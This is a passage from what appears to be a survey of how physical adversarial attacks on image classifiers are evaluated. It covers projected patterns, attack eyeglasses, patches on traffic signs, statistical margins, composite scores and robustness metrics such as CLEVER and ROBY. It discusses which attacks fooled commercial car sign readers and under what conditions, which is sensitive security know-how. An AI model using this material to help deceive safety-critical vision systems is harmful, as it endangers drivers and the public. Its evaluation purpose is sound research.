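If an attack is tested from the same positions used to design it, a high success rate may mean only that the pattern suits those positions. Han, Deng and Huang (2026) avoid this problem in *VIPA*, which tests an attack that projects a pattern onto an object. They photographed each scene from 18 positions, built a simulation from the photographs, and computed one pattern to work from all 18. They then projected it onto the real object and tested it from 20 new, randomly chosen positions. At each position, they also projected the patterns from rival methods, so that all the methods were compared from the same views.

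Across five scenes and three image classifiers, the pattern caused any wrong label in 74.9% of cases on average and the chosen label in 32.0%. The best competing method reached 58.3% and 18.8%. On three other scenes, the researchers varied the number of positions used in the search. At new positions, a pattern computed for a single position caused a wrong label in 50.7% of cases and the chosen label in 10.2%. For a pattern computed for five positions, the rates were 68.5% and 20.7%.

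The paper lists the 20 test positions for one scene, an envelope. All were between 63 and 75 centimetres away and at least 10 degrees off-centre, so they test new angles thoroughly but new distances hardly at all. The camera and projector also stayed the same throughout, so a claim about other cameras would require a test with at least one camera that the search never used.

The untargeted figure also needs a control. Han, Deng and Huang define the true label as the one a classifier returns from most positions under plain grey light. If the classifier returns another label at three of the 20 positions without any attack, those three could count as successes for the attack.

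An attack can't be tested fairly on views that were used to choose it or its settings. Athalye and colleagues set the penalty weight λ for each simulated object by checking candidates on 100 held-out poses, then drew new poses for the final score. Physical trials also need three separate groups of views, one for computing the pattern, one for choosing between candidates, and one reserved for the final test.

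### How many independent trials a video contains

Suppose ten people wear attack glasses, the evaluator records 100 frames of each, and the attack succeeds in 70% of the 1,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.028,

or about 3 percentage points. But frames of one person share the face, the printed glasses, the room and often the target. If the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next.

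The intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly frames of the same person agree. It is 0 if one frame says nothing about the others, and 1 if all frames of a person have the same result. For k people with m frames each, the effective number of independent trials is

n_eff = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, this is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 19.8. The margin becomes 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 19.8) = 0.20, or 20 points. With only ten people, the multiplier should be nearer 2.26 than 1.96, which increases the margin to 23 points.

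Lengthening the videos to 1,000 frames per person raises the effective number of independent frames only from 19.8 to 19.98. For k people and a correlation of ρ between frames of the same person, that number can never exceed k/ρ, which is 20 here. Doubling the number of people doubles the effective number. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore gains more precision by recruiting more wearers and printing more glasses than by recording longer videos.

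The eyeglass trials also imply a correlation of about 0.5. Their twelve impersonation rates have a variance of 0.113. Independent frames with an average success rate of 68% would each have a variance of 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.22, and the ratio of the two variances is roughly 0.5. The 68% therefore has a margin of error of about 21 points, even though it is based on some 900 frames.

That calculation groups the frames by attack, meaning one wearer with one target on one network. Grouping them by wearer would have hidden most of the variation, since the three wearers' average impersonation rates were similar, at 69%, 70% and 64%. In the earlier attack on recognition, the wearer made most of the difference, as the 9% rate for one wearer shows. Nobody knows beforehand which grouping will matter, so it is wise to publish the rate for every attack and let readers regroup them. A simple way to get a sound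 margin of error is to average within each group and treat those averages as the data. To analyze head angle and light, Sharif and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that can account for such groups.

The printed turtle is an extreme case because its 82% success rate comes from 100 photographs of a single object. The margin of error is about 8 points for that turtle. For printed objects in general, the sample is one object, or two including the baseball, whose success rate was 23 points lower.

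Clustering is most misleading when an attack never succeeds. If an attack fails in all of 1,000 independent frames, its true success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the frames come from ten wearers, none of whom ever evaded the classifier, the same reasoning shows only that fewer than about 26% of wearers could, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%.

### Rendered benchmarks

Physical trials are slow, so they involve few people and objects. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) criticise small physical tests of patches for this reason, and also because researchers use different printers, angles and light, so their results can't be compared. They instead draw the patch onto real street photographs. Their benchmark has 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 photographs, and each sign comes with instructions for making a digital patch look as if it were stuck to it.

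The instructions have two parts. Four reference points on the sign determine how the patch should tilt and shrink. Two numbers, α and β, then adjust its brightness:

rendered patch = α × patch + β.

The team estimates α and β from the darker and lighter pixels of the sign in the photograph. On a sign in shadow, where these pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, β is 0.1 and α is 0.4, so a black pixel of the patch becomes 0.1 and a white one 0.5. Gradients can pass through both parts, so an attacker can run EOT over thousands of real scenes.

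To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the printed patch with the rendered one. The best brightness method had a typical error of 0.11 per pixel value, or about 28 steps out of 255. This is more than three times the usual limit for digital attacks, so the rendering would be useless for testing faint noise. Patches use much larger contrasts and should tolerate this error better.

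Hingun and colleagues tested object detectors, which have to find a sign in the scene as well as name it, so the attack success rates they measured don't apply directly to classifiers that receive a cropped sign. Existing patch attacks failed on most of the images, although their success rates on simpler benchmarks are close to 100%. An attack's success on a synthetic version of the benchmark was a poor predictor of its success on the realistic version. Lighting and the position of the patch had the largest effects, and perspective had a somewhat smaller one. Training detectors on attacked signs stopped the attacks almost completely and only slightly reduced accuracy on unattacked signs.

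The researchers conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. That is reasonable for the attacks they ran, but any search for attacks gives only a lower limit on the threat, and attackers can also choose which sign to target. The signs' physical size is also uncertain. Stop signs in the United States can be 24, 36 or 48 inches across, and the team can't tell which from the photographs, so it assumes one standard size for each type of sign. A 10-inch patch covers four times as large a share of the smallest stop sign as of the largest.

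The rendered benchmark covers thousands of places, but it uses a simple formula for light and separate photographs rather than the sequence a car's camera records as it drives past. A physical trial uses real light, ink and image sequences, but covers only a handful of objects. It makes sense to use rendering to compare many patterns and conditions, then print a few of the patterns and photograph them in some of the same conditions. If the rendered and photographed success rates differ in those shared conditions, the other rendered results deserve less trust.

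### When the target is a whole system

Almost all of these tests fed single images to a network that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. A commercial product adds software around the network, and attackers usually can't see inside the product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers designed and printed altered speed-limit signs without access to the car's software, and say that the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving.

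A later and much larger measurement on several commercial traffic-sign systems had more mixed results. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they didn't generalise to the others, and overall success rates were much lower than the academic results had suggested. A likely reason is that today's commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected.

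Memory has opposite effects on attacks that hide a real sign and attacks that make the car see a sign that isn't there. Take a car at 50 km/h that can read signs from 40 metres away. It has 2.9 seconds before it passes the sign, which is about 86 frames at 30 frames per second. Assume that the system stores a sign after recognising it once, and that p is the attack's success rate per frame. If frames were independent, the attack would succeed on a whole drive with probability

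hiding a sign: p⁸⁶,

inventing a sign: 1 − (1 − p)⁸⁶.

A hiding attack that works in 99% of frames would then succeed on only 42% of drives, because the car needs to detect the sign in just one frame. An attack that creates a false sign in 1% of frames would succeed on 58% of drives. Ranking the two attacks by their success rate per frame would therefore put the hiding attack first, even though it succeeds on fewer drives.

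Frames aren't independent, so neither 42% nor 58% is a forecast of the share of drives on which an attack would succeed. If the hiding attack's failures were all concentrated in the same few drives, it could succeed on as many as 99% of drives. The per-frame rate can't determine this share, which can only be measured by driving past the sign repeatedly and counting the drives on which the attack succeeds. For an attack that makes the classifier mistake one real sign for another, the outcome also depends on whether the system keeps its first reading or its latest.

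Many systems act only after several matching frames, so the order of an attack's successes and failures matters. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier in 60 of 100 frames. One repeatedly succeeds in three frames and then fails in two. The other succeeds in the first 60 frames. A system that needs ten matching frames in a row would be fooled only by the second attack.

A false reading does not always lead to a wrong action. For example, a car may only display the speed limit and leave the driver to react, or it may check the reading against a map. An evaluator with access to the complete system should report how often the car braked, the door opened or the alarm stayed silent. An evaluator with access only to the classifier can save the result for every frame in order, so that others can work out what a given decision rule would have done.

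### What a physical test should report

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Printer, material and number of prints | Colours differ between printers, and Athalye and colleagues found that they also vary between prints |
| Camera, resolution and any cropping | These determine how much of the pattern reaches the classifier |
| Distances, angles and light, and who chose them | They define the viewing conditions in V |
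| Views used in the search | Success from those positions may not carry over to others |
| Patterns and targets that the team tried and dropped | Leaving out failures raises the average |
| Frames excluded, with reasons | The success rate depends on the denominator |
| A control object without the attack | Some errors happen anyway |
| The rate for each wearer, object or drive | Readers can't work out the margin from a pooled figure |
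| Whether success means a frame, a run of frames or a wrong action | The same video can give very different rates |

Excluding frames in which the software finds no face can change a result more than the attack does. Suppose a video has 100 frames, the software finds no face in 40 of them, and the network misidentifies the wearer in 45 of the other 60. The wearer avoids recognition in 75% of the frames with a detected face, or in 85% of all frames if an undetected face also counts as avoiding recognition, as it would for someone hiding from a watchlist camera. For someone who has to be recognised as an employee to open a door, an undetected face is a failure, so the success rate can't exceed 45% of all frames.

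The control should resemble the attack in everything except the computed pattern, for instance the same printed frames with an ordinary design. Sharif and colleagues ran such a check on image files, using glasses from a generator they hadn't yet trained to attack. With these glasses, the smaller VGG network misidentified people 3% of the time and the larger OpenFace network 22%. If an attack reached 30% on both networks, it would have added 27 points on VGG but only 8 on OpenFace.

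## Comparing classifiers and combining the results

Someone choosing between two classifiers needs a way to combine the findings on how often attacks fool each one, whether anyone could carry the attacks out, and whether people would notice. These findings can conflict. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, measures success and imperceptibility separately and notes that the two goals are often at odds, because stronger changes usually succeed more often but are easier to see.

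### Limits, curves and composite scores

The measure V uses hard limits to exclude attacks that nobody could carry out or that people would notice. It is the success rate of the best attacks that remain. V is easy to interpret, but it depends on where the evaluator sets the limits. For example, if the limit is that at most 10% of people flag a pattern, V fully counts a pattern that 9% flag but ignores one that 11% flag.

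The evaluator can avoid choosing a single noticing limit by measuring V at many limits and plotting the results as a trade-off curve, just as V(B) plots success against the attacker's budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves for Lp limits, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) used them to compare published networks. The table gives the share of small photographs that each network mislabels under attack.

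| L∞ limit | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Wide margins and adversarial training | Wide margins for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

The network with adversarial training is the best of the four at a limit of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Papers that use these photographs typically set limits of up to 10/255, so all three limits are reasonable, and a paper that reported only one could have ranked this network first or last. Of 22 recent papers that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 reported a single limit.

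Testing at a few more limits doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of limits with no limit in common, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier wins at every limit in the first set and the other wins at every limit in the second. Such classifiers are contrived, but the proof means that results at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 don't guarantee how classifiers will rank at 3/255.

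If one classifier's curve lies below the other's at every limit, that classifier is the better choice whichever limit is chosen. Dai and colleagues apply this idea, known as Pareto dominance, when they compare attacks at equal success rates. For physical attacks, *DynamicPAE* (2024) has a setting that controls stealthiness. It also plots attack performance against image distortion.

When two classifiers' curves cross, someone has to decide which part of the curves matters, because an average or an area can hide the difference between them. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) describes one such summary, a "hardness" metric that integrates the average distortion over the success rate. Suppose faint patterns fool classifier A on 10% of signs and bold patterns fool it on 50%, while each kind fools classifier B on 30%. Both classifiers average 30%, but A is much safer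 if people are watching for bold patterns, and B is much safer if nobody is.

A composite score goes further and merges different quantities, such as success and similarity, into one number.

### How weights decide a ranking

Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, attack deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as real or computer-generated. The attacker wants a fake to pass as real. Alongside the ordinary success rate they report one weighted by SSIM, the similarity index that compares an altered image with its original:

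weighted success = average over images of [ SSIM(x, x′) if the attack succeeds, 0 if it fails ].

They describe this as a diagnostic and "not a probability". A success with an SSIM of 0.56 adds 0.56 to the sum, but that doesn't mean 56% of observers would miss the attack. The table shows two of the attacks on one detector. The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages, using the square root of SSIM as the weight.

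| Attack | Success rate | Average SSIM | Weighted by SSIM | Weighted by √SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from AutoAttack | 19.6% | 0.559 | 0.108 | 0.147 |
| TI-FGSM | 15.1% | 0.904 | 0.136 | 0.144 |

PGD ranks above TI-FGSM on unweighted success, below it when success is weighted by SSIM, and narrowly above it when the weight is the square root of SSIM. Nothing about how people see images makes SSIM a better weight than its square root, so the order of these two attacks depends partly on an arbitrary choice of formula.

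A hard limit on SSIM has the same weakness, but the weakness is easier to spot because readers can see the limit and object to it. PGD would keep most of its successes and stay ahead with a minimum of 0.5, but it would lose nearly all of them with a minimum of 0.7.

*VIPA*, the projector study, averages success over three settings of a visibility threshold, 4, 5 and 6. Here are its results for two older attacks when any wrong label counts:

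| Threshold | SPAA | CAPAA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.67% | 53.33% |
| 5 | 54.67% | 58.00% |
| 6 | 62.67% | 59.33% |
| Average | 58.33% | 56.89% |

SPAA wins on average because the three thresholds are weighted equally. CAPAA would win if the middle threshold had more than about 54% of the weight and the other two split the rest evenly. Each percentage comes from 300 classifications (five scenes, 20 positions and three classifiers), so the gap at threshold 5 is only ten classifications. Results from the same scene are also not independent.

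A more basic problem with reading these rows as points on a trade-off curve is that the threshold guides the search without capping what it can return. CAPAA's average colour difference is 1.64 at all three settings, so its three rows are nearly three runs of the same attack. SPAA's rises from 1.58 to 1.94, and at threshold 6 it succeeds slightly more often but with a more visible pattern. The study's own attack ranks first at every threshold and has a lower average colour difference than both older attacks at thresholds 5 and 6, so its ranking doesn't depend on the averaging.

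Wei and colleagues' hiPAA score for physical attacks has more parts: effectiveness, stealthiness, robustness, practicability, aesthetics and economics. All six are worth assessing, but adding them up lets a high score on one make up for failure on another. If the six parts had equal weight and each was scored from 0 to 1, an ordinary pair of glasses that never fools a classifier would score 0 for effectiveness but could score close to 1 on the other five, for a total of about 0.83. It would then rank above an attack that scored 0.8 on all six. Multiplying the parts prevents this result, because a zero on any part makes the whole score zero, but the evaluator still has to decide how much each part counts.

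Robustness and stealth can also favour different attacks. In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024), two patch attacks kept most of their success when the camera's distance and angle changed, but their SSIM was below 0.7. Two subtler attacks, RFLA and CleanSheet, were less noticeable but lost much more of their success. Among these four, the patches rank first if robustness has most of the weight, and the subtler attacks rank first if SSIM does. The paper's own method was more robust than all four and scored better for stealth than the subtler attacks, so it would rank first under any positive weights.

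### Ranking attacks and ranking classifiers

All of these composites rank attacks, but a buyer choosing a face recogniser wants to rank classifiers. The buyer can use the same data by comparing each attack's success rate across classifiers. In the deepfake study, the strongest attack fooled one detector, ViT-B/16, on 44.3% of 713 low-quality fakes and another, Swin-B, on 40.8%. The order of the detectors depends on the attack, since DI-FGSM succeeded slightly more often against Swin-B (4.7%) than against ViT-B/16 (3.8%).

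To compare the detectors themselves, an evaluator would count a detector as failing on a fake if any of the attacks worked. This would still not show how well either detector resists a white-box attacker, because the researchers computed every attack on other networks. *VIPA* averages over its three classifiers, which suits a comparison of attacks but hides any difference between the classifiers. *PADetBench* (2025), a benchmark of physical attacks on object detectors with over 8,000 evaluations, compares both the attacks and the detectors.

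A researcher ranking attacks may want to give higher scores to those that are harder to notice. When the goal is to rank classifiers, the attacks are only a means of measuring them, so it is enough to apply the same limit on how noticeable an attack can be to both classifiers.

### Two classifiers on the same 400 signs

In an invented example, an evaluator compares classifiers A and B on 400 road signs that both classify correctly when the signs haven't been tampered with. The evaluator first searches for sticker patterns with no limit on how noticeable they can be, then repeats the search, applying a limit from the start. Finally, the evaluator prints the patterns from the second search and photographs them on the signs. In this last test, a sign counts as lost if the classifier misclassifies it from most of the test positions.

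| Test | Signs lost by A | Signs lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| Image files, no noticing limit | 240 (60%) | 200 (50%) |
| Image files, noticing limit in the search | 60 (15%) | 120 (30%) |
| Printed patterns, noticing limit in the search | 40 (10%) | 60 (15%) |

B looks safer in the top row and A in the other two. The order reverses because most attacks on A need bold patterns. Only 60 of the 240 signs on which A fails have a pattern that people would overlook, compared with 120 of 200 for B. Printing then narrows the gap. The 2024 survey of vision attacks uses "destruction rate" for the share of adversarial examples that stop working after being printed or photographed. Here the rate is 33% for A and 50% for B. A plausible explanation is that B is vulnerable to fine detail, which people miss but cameras also tend to blur.

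A is the better choice if drivers or road workers would act on a suspicious sign. The last row leaves out the bold patterns, so to compare the classifiers for a place where nobody looks at the signs, the evaluator would have to print those patterns as well.

After the physical trials the difference is 20 signs, or 5 percentage points. To judge how much of that could be chance, the evaluator should use the fact that both classifiers faced the same signs. Of the 400, both classifiers lose 20. A alone loses another 20, B alone loses 40, and neither loses the remaining 320. Only the 60 signs on which they differ can separate them. Write b for the signs that only A loses, c for those that only B loses, and n for the total. The difference and its 95% margin of error are

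(c − b) / n = (40 − 20) / 400 = 0.05,

1.96 × √( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) / n = 1.96 × √(60 − 1) / 400 = 0.038.

The interval therefore runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. McNemar's test uses the same 60 signs. If the two classifiers were equally vulnerable, these signs would split between them like tosses of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen a little over 1% of the time.

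The totals of 40 and 60 are not enough to work this out, because the interval depends on the overlap.

| Signs lost by both | Lost by A only | Lost by B only | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 0.1 to 9.9 points |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 1.2 to 8.8 points |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 2.9 to 7.1 points |

If the evaluator had treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of 400 signs, the interval would have been 0.4 to 9.6 points.

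Korgialas and colleagues used a paired test to compare their attack with its predecessor on the 713 fakes. The new attack succeeded on 44.3% of them and the old one on 39.6%. The new attack alone succeeded on 74 images, and the old one alone on 40. The paired interval for the gain is 1.9 to 7.7 points, which excludes zero. The separate 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap (40.7% to 48.0% and 36.1% to 43.2%), so many readers who saw only those would think the difference could easily be chance. Korgialas and colleagues didn't run the paired test on high-quality images or on the other detector, and for the high-quality images they claim only a consistent ordering.

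The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, so an evaluator needs to group signs that share a street or a printed pattern, as with frames of one video. It also accounts only for chance in the choice of these 400 signs. If a better search found printable, unnoticed patterns for 20 more signs against A alone, the two classifiers would tie, and nobody could have predicted that using a statistical test on the original results.

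### What makes a comparison fair

**Search effort.** Both classifiers should face the same number of attempts, steps and restarts. In the deepfake study, the simple attacks made 300 passes through the networks used to compute them, AutoAttack's PGD made about 5,000 and the new attack made about 13,400. Korgialas and colleagues publish these counts and don't claim that the computing was equal. Their settings also let the new attack raise its L∞ limit to as much as 16/255 when it stalls, while the simple attacks were limited to 8/255. These advantages may explain some of the new attack's lead.

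Attacks given the same amount of computing aren't always equally strong, because a classifier that masks its gradients can make an attack use up its allowance with little success. A useful check is to plot how many signs each classifier gets wrong under attack against the computing used. If one curve has levelled off and the other is still climbing, it is too early to compare the classifiers.

**Adapted attacks.** The evaluator should compute attacks against each classifier separately, because reusing patterns designed for A on B will usually make B look more robust. The evaluator can then try every pattern on both classifiers, which takes little extra work, and keep any additional successes. The deepfake study also tested two defences without adapting the attack to them. The success rate against ViT-B/16 fell from 44.3% to 19.8% after adversarial training and to 27.6% with random resizing.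 Korgialas and colleagues say that a broader claim about robustness would need an adaptive test, for example one that averages over the random resizing. Until someone runs such a test, these figures are weak evidence about which defence is better.

Using the same full set of attacks on both classifiers also matters. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli looked for attacks that an evaluator could safely omit because another attack did much the same thing. They ran 12 attacks in many configurations on 100 small photographs and two networks, and described each altered image with 12 distance measures. Attacks that changed images by similar amounts did not reliably have similar chances of success or detection, and the researchers concluded that dropping any attack weakens the test of a defence. The study is small, but it gives no support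 for testing A with one attack and B with a supposedly equivalent one.

**Denominator and clean accuracy.** In the example, both classifiers classified every sign correctly when there was no attack. Suppose instead that A misclassifies 100 signs without an attack and B misclassifies 4, and that attacks cause A to misclassify another 40 and B another 60.

| Denominator | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Only signs the classifier read correctly | 40 of 300 (13%) | 60 of 396 (15%) |
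| All signs, with ordinary errors counted as lost | 140 of 400 (35%) | 64 of 400 (16%) |

A scores slightly better in the top row because the 100 signs it misclassified without an attack were excluded from the test. V uses the bottom row. The top row is useful for studying the errors that attacks add, but it tests the classifiers on different signs, so a paired comparison has to use only the signs that both classified correctly without an attack. Whichever row is used, accuracy without attack should appear beside the result.

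Readers can't always tell from a published formula which denominator the researchers used. Under the formula in the deepfake study, every fake labelled real counts as a success, whether or not the attack caused the error. The detector ViT-B/16 mislabels about 1.4% of the untouched fakes (ten images), yet several attacks that barely alter an image have success rates of 0.3% or 0.4% (two or three images). The researchers may have excluded fakes that the detector mislabelled without an attack, but the paper's definition doesn't include that exclusion.

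**Limits chosen in advance.** An evaluator who sees the results first can make either A or B win by choosing a row of the table. Writing down the noticing limit, the goal and the main comparison beforehand prevents this. It also limits the number of chances to find a difference by luck. Twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Korgialas and colleagues made twelve comparisons, so they used a correction that requires stronger evidence for each.

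One drawback of announcing a limit in advance is that engineers can train for it. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks trained at a limit of 0.1 changed slope at about that limit. Training may have pushed the errors just beyond the limit, where a test at that limit would miss them. The evaluator can set the main limit publicly and still measure the rest of the curve.

### The case for and against one number

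People who buy or approve a classifier have to decide yes or no, and they can't read that decision directly from a table of nine measures. If the evaluator doesn't combine the measures, readers will do it themselves, probably with less care. A single agreed score also makes it harder for researchers to report whichever measure came out best, and others can later check whether the score predicted real attacks.

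A composite score can be meaningful if its parts are probabilities. Suppose one sticker fools the classifier 90% of the time and escapes notice 30% of the time, while another fools it 50% of the time and escapes notice 80% of the time. If the two events are independent, the first sticker causes an unnoticed error in 27% of attempts and the second in 40%. The second is the better choice for the attacker, so 40% is the number to report for that sign. This is a version of V that replaces the yes-or-no noticing test with the share of people who miss the attack, measured in a study like those described earlier.

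However, the two probabilities are often not independent. If the sticker fools the classifier mainly at close range, and people also notice it mainly at close range, the product overstates how often the sticker fools the classifier without being noticed. Recording the classifier's output and people's reactions from the same positions would show by how much. The score also leaves out the attacker's effort. There is no natural way to weigh effort against either probability, so a budget limit is still the better way to account for it.

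The main argument against a single number is that classifiers with the same score can need different remedies. One might fail often against patterns that most people spot, while another fails rarely but against patterns that nobody spots. Posting a guard would help only with the first. If the score is a composite with arbitrary weights, it also can't be tested, because nobody can say what a value such as 0.31 predicts.

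If a decision requires a single number, the success rate under stated limits is the most defensible, because it counts attacks that can happen. The evaluator can publish the trade-off curve beside it, along with a file that lists, for each sign and pattern, the result on both classifiers, the share of people who flagged the pattern and the cost of making it. A reader who prefers a noticing limit of 5% instead of 10% can then recalculate the success rate from the tested patterns, though a full answer would require a new search under the stricter limit.

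## What can be proved and what a score only suggests

A classifier can look safe because attacks on it failed, because a formula gave it a good score, or because someone proved that no attack of a certain kind exists. Only the proof rules out attacks that nobody has tried, and only for the input changes it covers.

### What failed attacks establish

Suppose an attack fails in all of n independent trials. If its true success rate were p, that would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

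p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 trials the limit is just under 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The trials have to be independent, and frames of one video are not.

The limit also applies only to the attack tested. Suppose an evaluator prints ten sticker patterns and tries each one 30 times. All 300 attempts fail, so the average success rate of the ten patterns is below about 1%. But an attacker would use the best of the ten, and because each pattern was tried only 30 times, the best one's success rate could be as high as about 9.5%. An eleventh pattern from a better search could work every time, and the 300 failures wouldn't rule that out.

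Even an attack success rate below 1% may be too high. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How CLEVER estimates a safe distance

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed a score, CLEVER, that was meant not to depend on any attack. It estimates how much an image can be altered before its label could change.

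The idea starts from a theorem. Let g(x) be the lead of the correct label's logit over another label's. For the 60 km/h sign with logits of 5 and 4, the lead is 1. The label can't change to the other one until the lead reaches zero. If a change of length 1 can never reduce the lead by more than L, then no change shorter than g(x)/L is enough. With L = 2, the sign is safe up to a distance of 0.5. L is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of g anywhere within a radius R of the image, so the theorem gives

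safe distance = min( g(x)/L, R ).

The cap at R is there because, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains, the estimated slope might not apply to larger changes.

For a large network nobody can compute L by checking every point, since an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. CLEVER therefore estimates it:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within radius R of the image, compute the length of g's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
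2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme-value theory allows only three families of distribution for the maximum of a large sample, and this is the one with a finite upper end.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted curve as L.

For an untargeted attack, the score is the smallest result over all the wrong labels.

The last two steps remove the guarantee. If g is very steep in one small region, 512,000 random points can easily miss it, and even a curve that fits the observed maxima well doesn't show how steep g is where no point was sampled. The estimate of L can then be too low, which makes the score too high.

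The score was sometimes too high in the original experiments, where Weng and colleagues compared it with the size of the changes that attacks had found. On the network Inception-v3, the L2 score was larger than a change that had fooled the network for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label. The share was at most 4% for two other ImageNet networks. The researchers note that the Inception-v3 errors were fairly small, but errors on smaller networks could be large. On one of these, with the easiest target label, the average score was 0.599, although an attack succeeded with an average change of 0.262. One such case shows that the score isn't a lower bound. Finding none on another network would prove little, because the attacks might have missed smaller changes.

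The score worked better as a rough guide. It was usually below the value the attacks found, and on most of the networks the two rose and fell together.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, summed up the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also described a network for which the estimate fails completely. It is an ordinary, fragile network with an added first step that rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The picture looks the same and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounded value stays constant between steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore finds a slope of zero at every random point it samples and gives the fragile network the highest possible score.

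The theorem requires a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a ramp. The ramps can be so narrow that the random points almost certainly miss them all. He added that digital computers round every number anyway, so similar failures can occur by accident, and CLEVER has no check that would warn the user.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a second paper by CLEVER's designers, responds that the score is intended for white-box use by people who know how the network processes its input. They can compute gradients as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged, as attackers do to defeat masked defences. The paper tests this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet pictures. With the runner-up label as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither step raised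 the score, which is the right result if neither makes the network more robust.

The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about, and Goodfellow had already granted that a user aware of the problem may be able to work around it. The reply doesn't help a user who is unaware of the masking, and the score remains an estimate. Some of the publicity for CLEVER was less careful. Chen (2018), one of its designers, wrote in the description of a conference talk, *How CLEVER is your neural network?*, that the score estimates a certified lower bound, "which means no attacks can be successful" below it. A certified bound does guarantee this, but an attack below the estimated score could still succeed. A more recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), accurately describes the method as estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients.

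### ROBY and the susceptibility ratio

ROBY is much cheaper because it uses only ordinary images. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, look at the features that a network computes just before it chooses a label. If the images of each class lie close together and the classes lie far apart, an attacker presumably has further to go. For classes i and j,

ROBY(i, j) = rᵢ + rⱼ − dᵢⱼ,

where r is the average distance of a class's images from their centre and d is the distance between the two centres. The score averages this over all pairs, after rescaling, and a lower score is meant to indicate a more robust network. (This follows the paper's algorithm. One of its printed formulas defines the spread of a class the other way round.)

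Chen and colleagues computed ROBY for ten network designs on each of three sets of small images. Its correlation with the success rate of PGD was between 0.89 and 0.98, at about 1% of the computing time. Those correlations are high, but each is based on ten networks without special training. For some networks, adversarial training barely changed the score on ordinary images. On one data set, ResNet101's score fell from 0.2088 to 0.2061, while MobileNetV2's rose from 0.3480 to 0.3567, which is slightly worse. Either the training did little for these two networks or the score does not reflect its effect.

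The susceptibility ratio measures how much a network magnifies a change to its input. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, divides the change in the network's output by the change in its input, then takes the geometric mean over many images and sizes of change. He finds each change with five steps of a gradient attack, so the ratio depends on an attack and gradient masking could distort it. Among his networks, the ratio correlated at −0.911 with accuracy under attack at one small radius.

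Kent also divides the distance to the nearest change of label by the ratio to approximate a certified radius. In his example, a network's output has to move by 0.474 before the label changes, so a ratio of 25 gives an estimated radius of 0.474/25 = 0.019. He warns that this substantially overestimates the real certified radius because the ratio is an average, not a maximum. If the ratio is 10 for nine images and 1,000 for a tenth image, the geometric mean is about 16, and the estimate for the tenth image is about 63 times too large. Kent argues that the larger radius is more useful in practice, since attacks within it are very likely to fail. That may hold for a typical image, but an attacker who can choose among road signs will look for one with an unusually high ratio.

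### Whether a score predicts physical evasion

The Carnegie Mellon project asked for "predictive metrics". A score computed without running an attack would qualify if it predicted how well attacks with printed glasses succeed. None of these three scores seems to have been shown to do this. Their designers compared them with digital attacks on image files.

There is also reason to doubt that they would pass. ROBY gives a network the same value whether the attacker has glasses, stickers or a projector, and whether or not a guard is watching. But changing any of these can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, as it did for classifiers A and B in the example with 400 signs, and a single score per network can't match both rankings. CLEVER does depend on a choice of norm and radius, but the radius in its main experiments was 5, and printed glasses can produce an L2 change of about 30 (calculated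 below).

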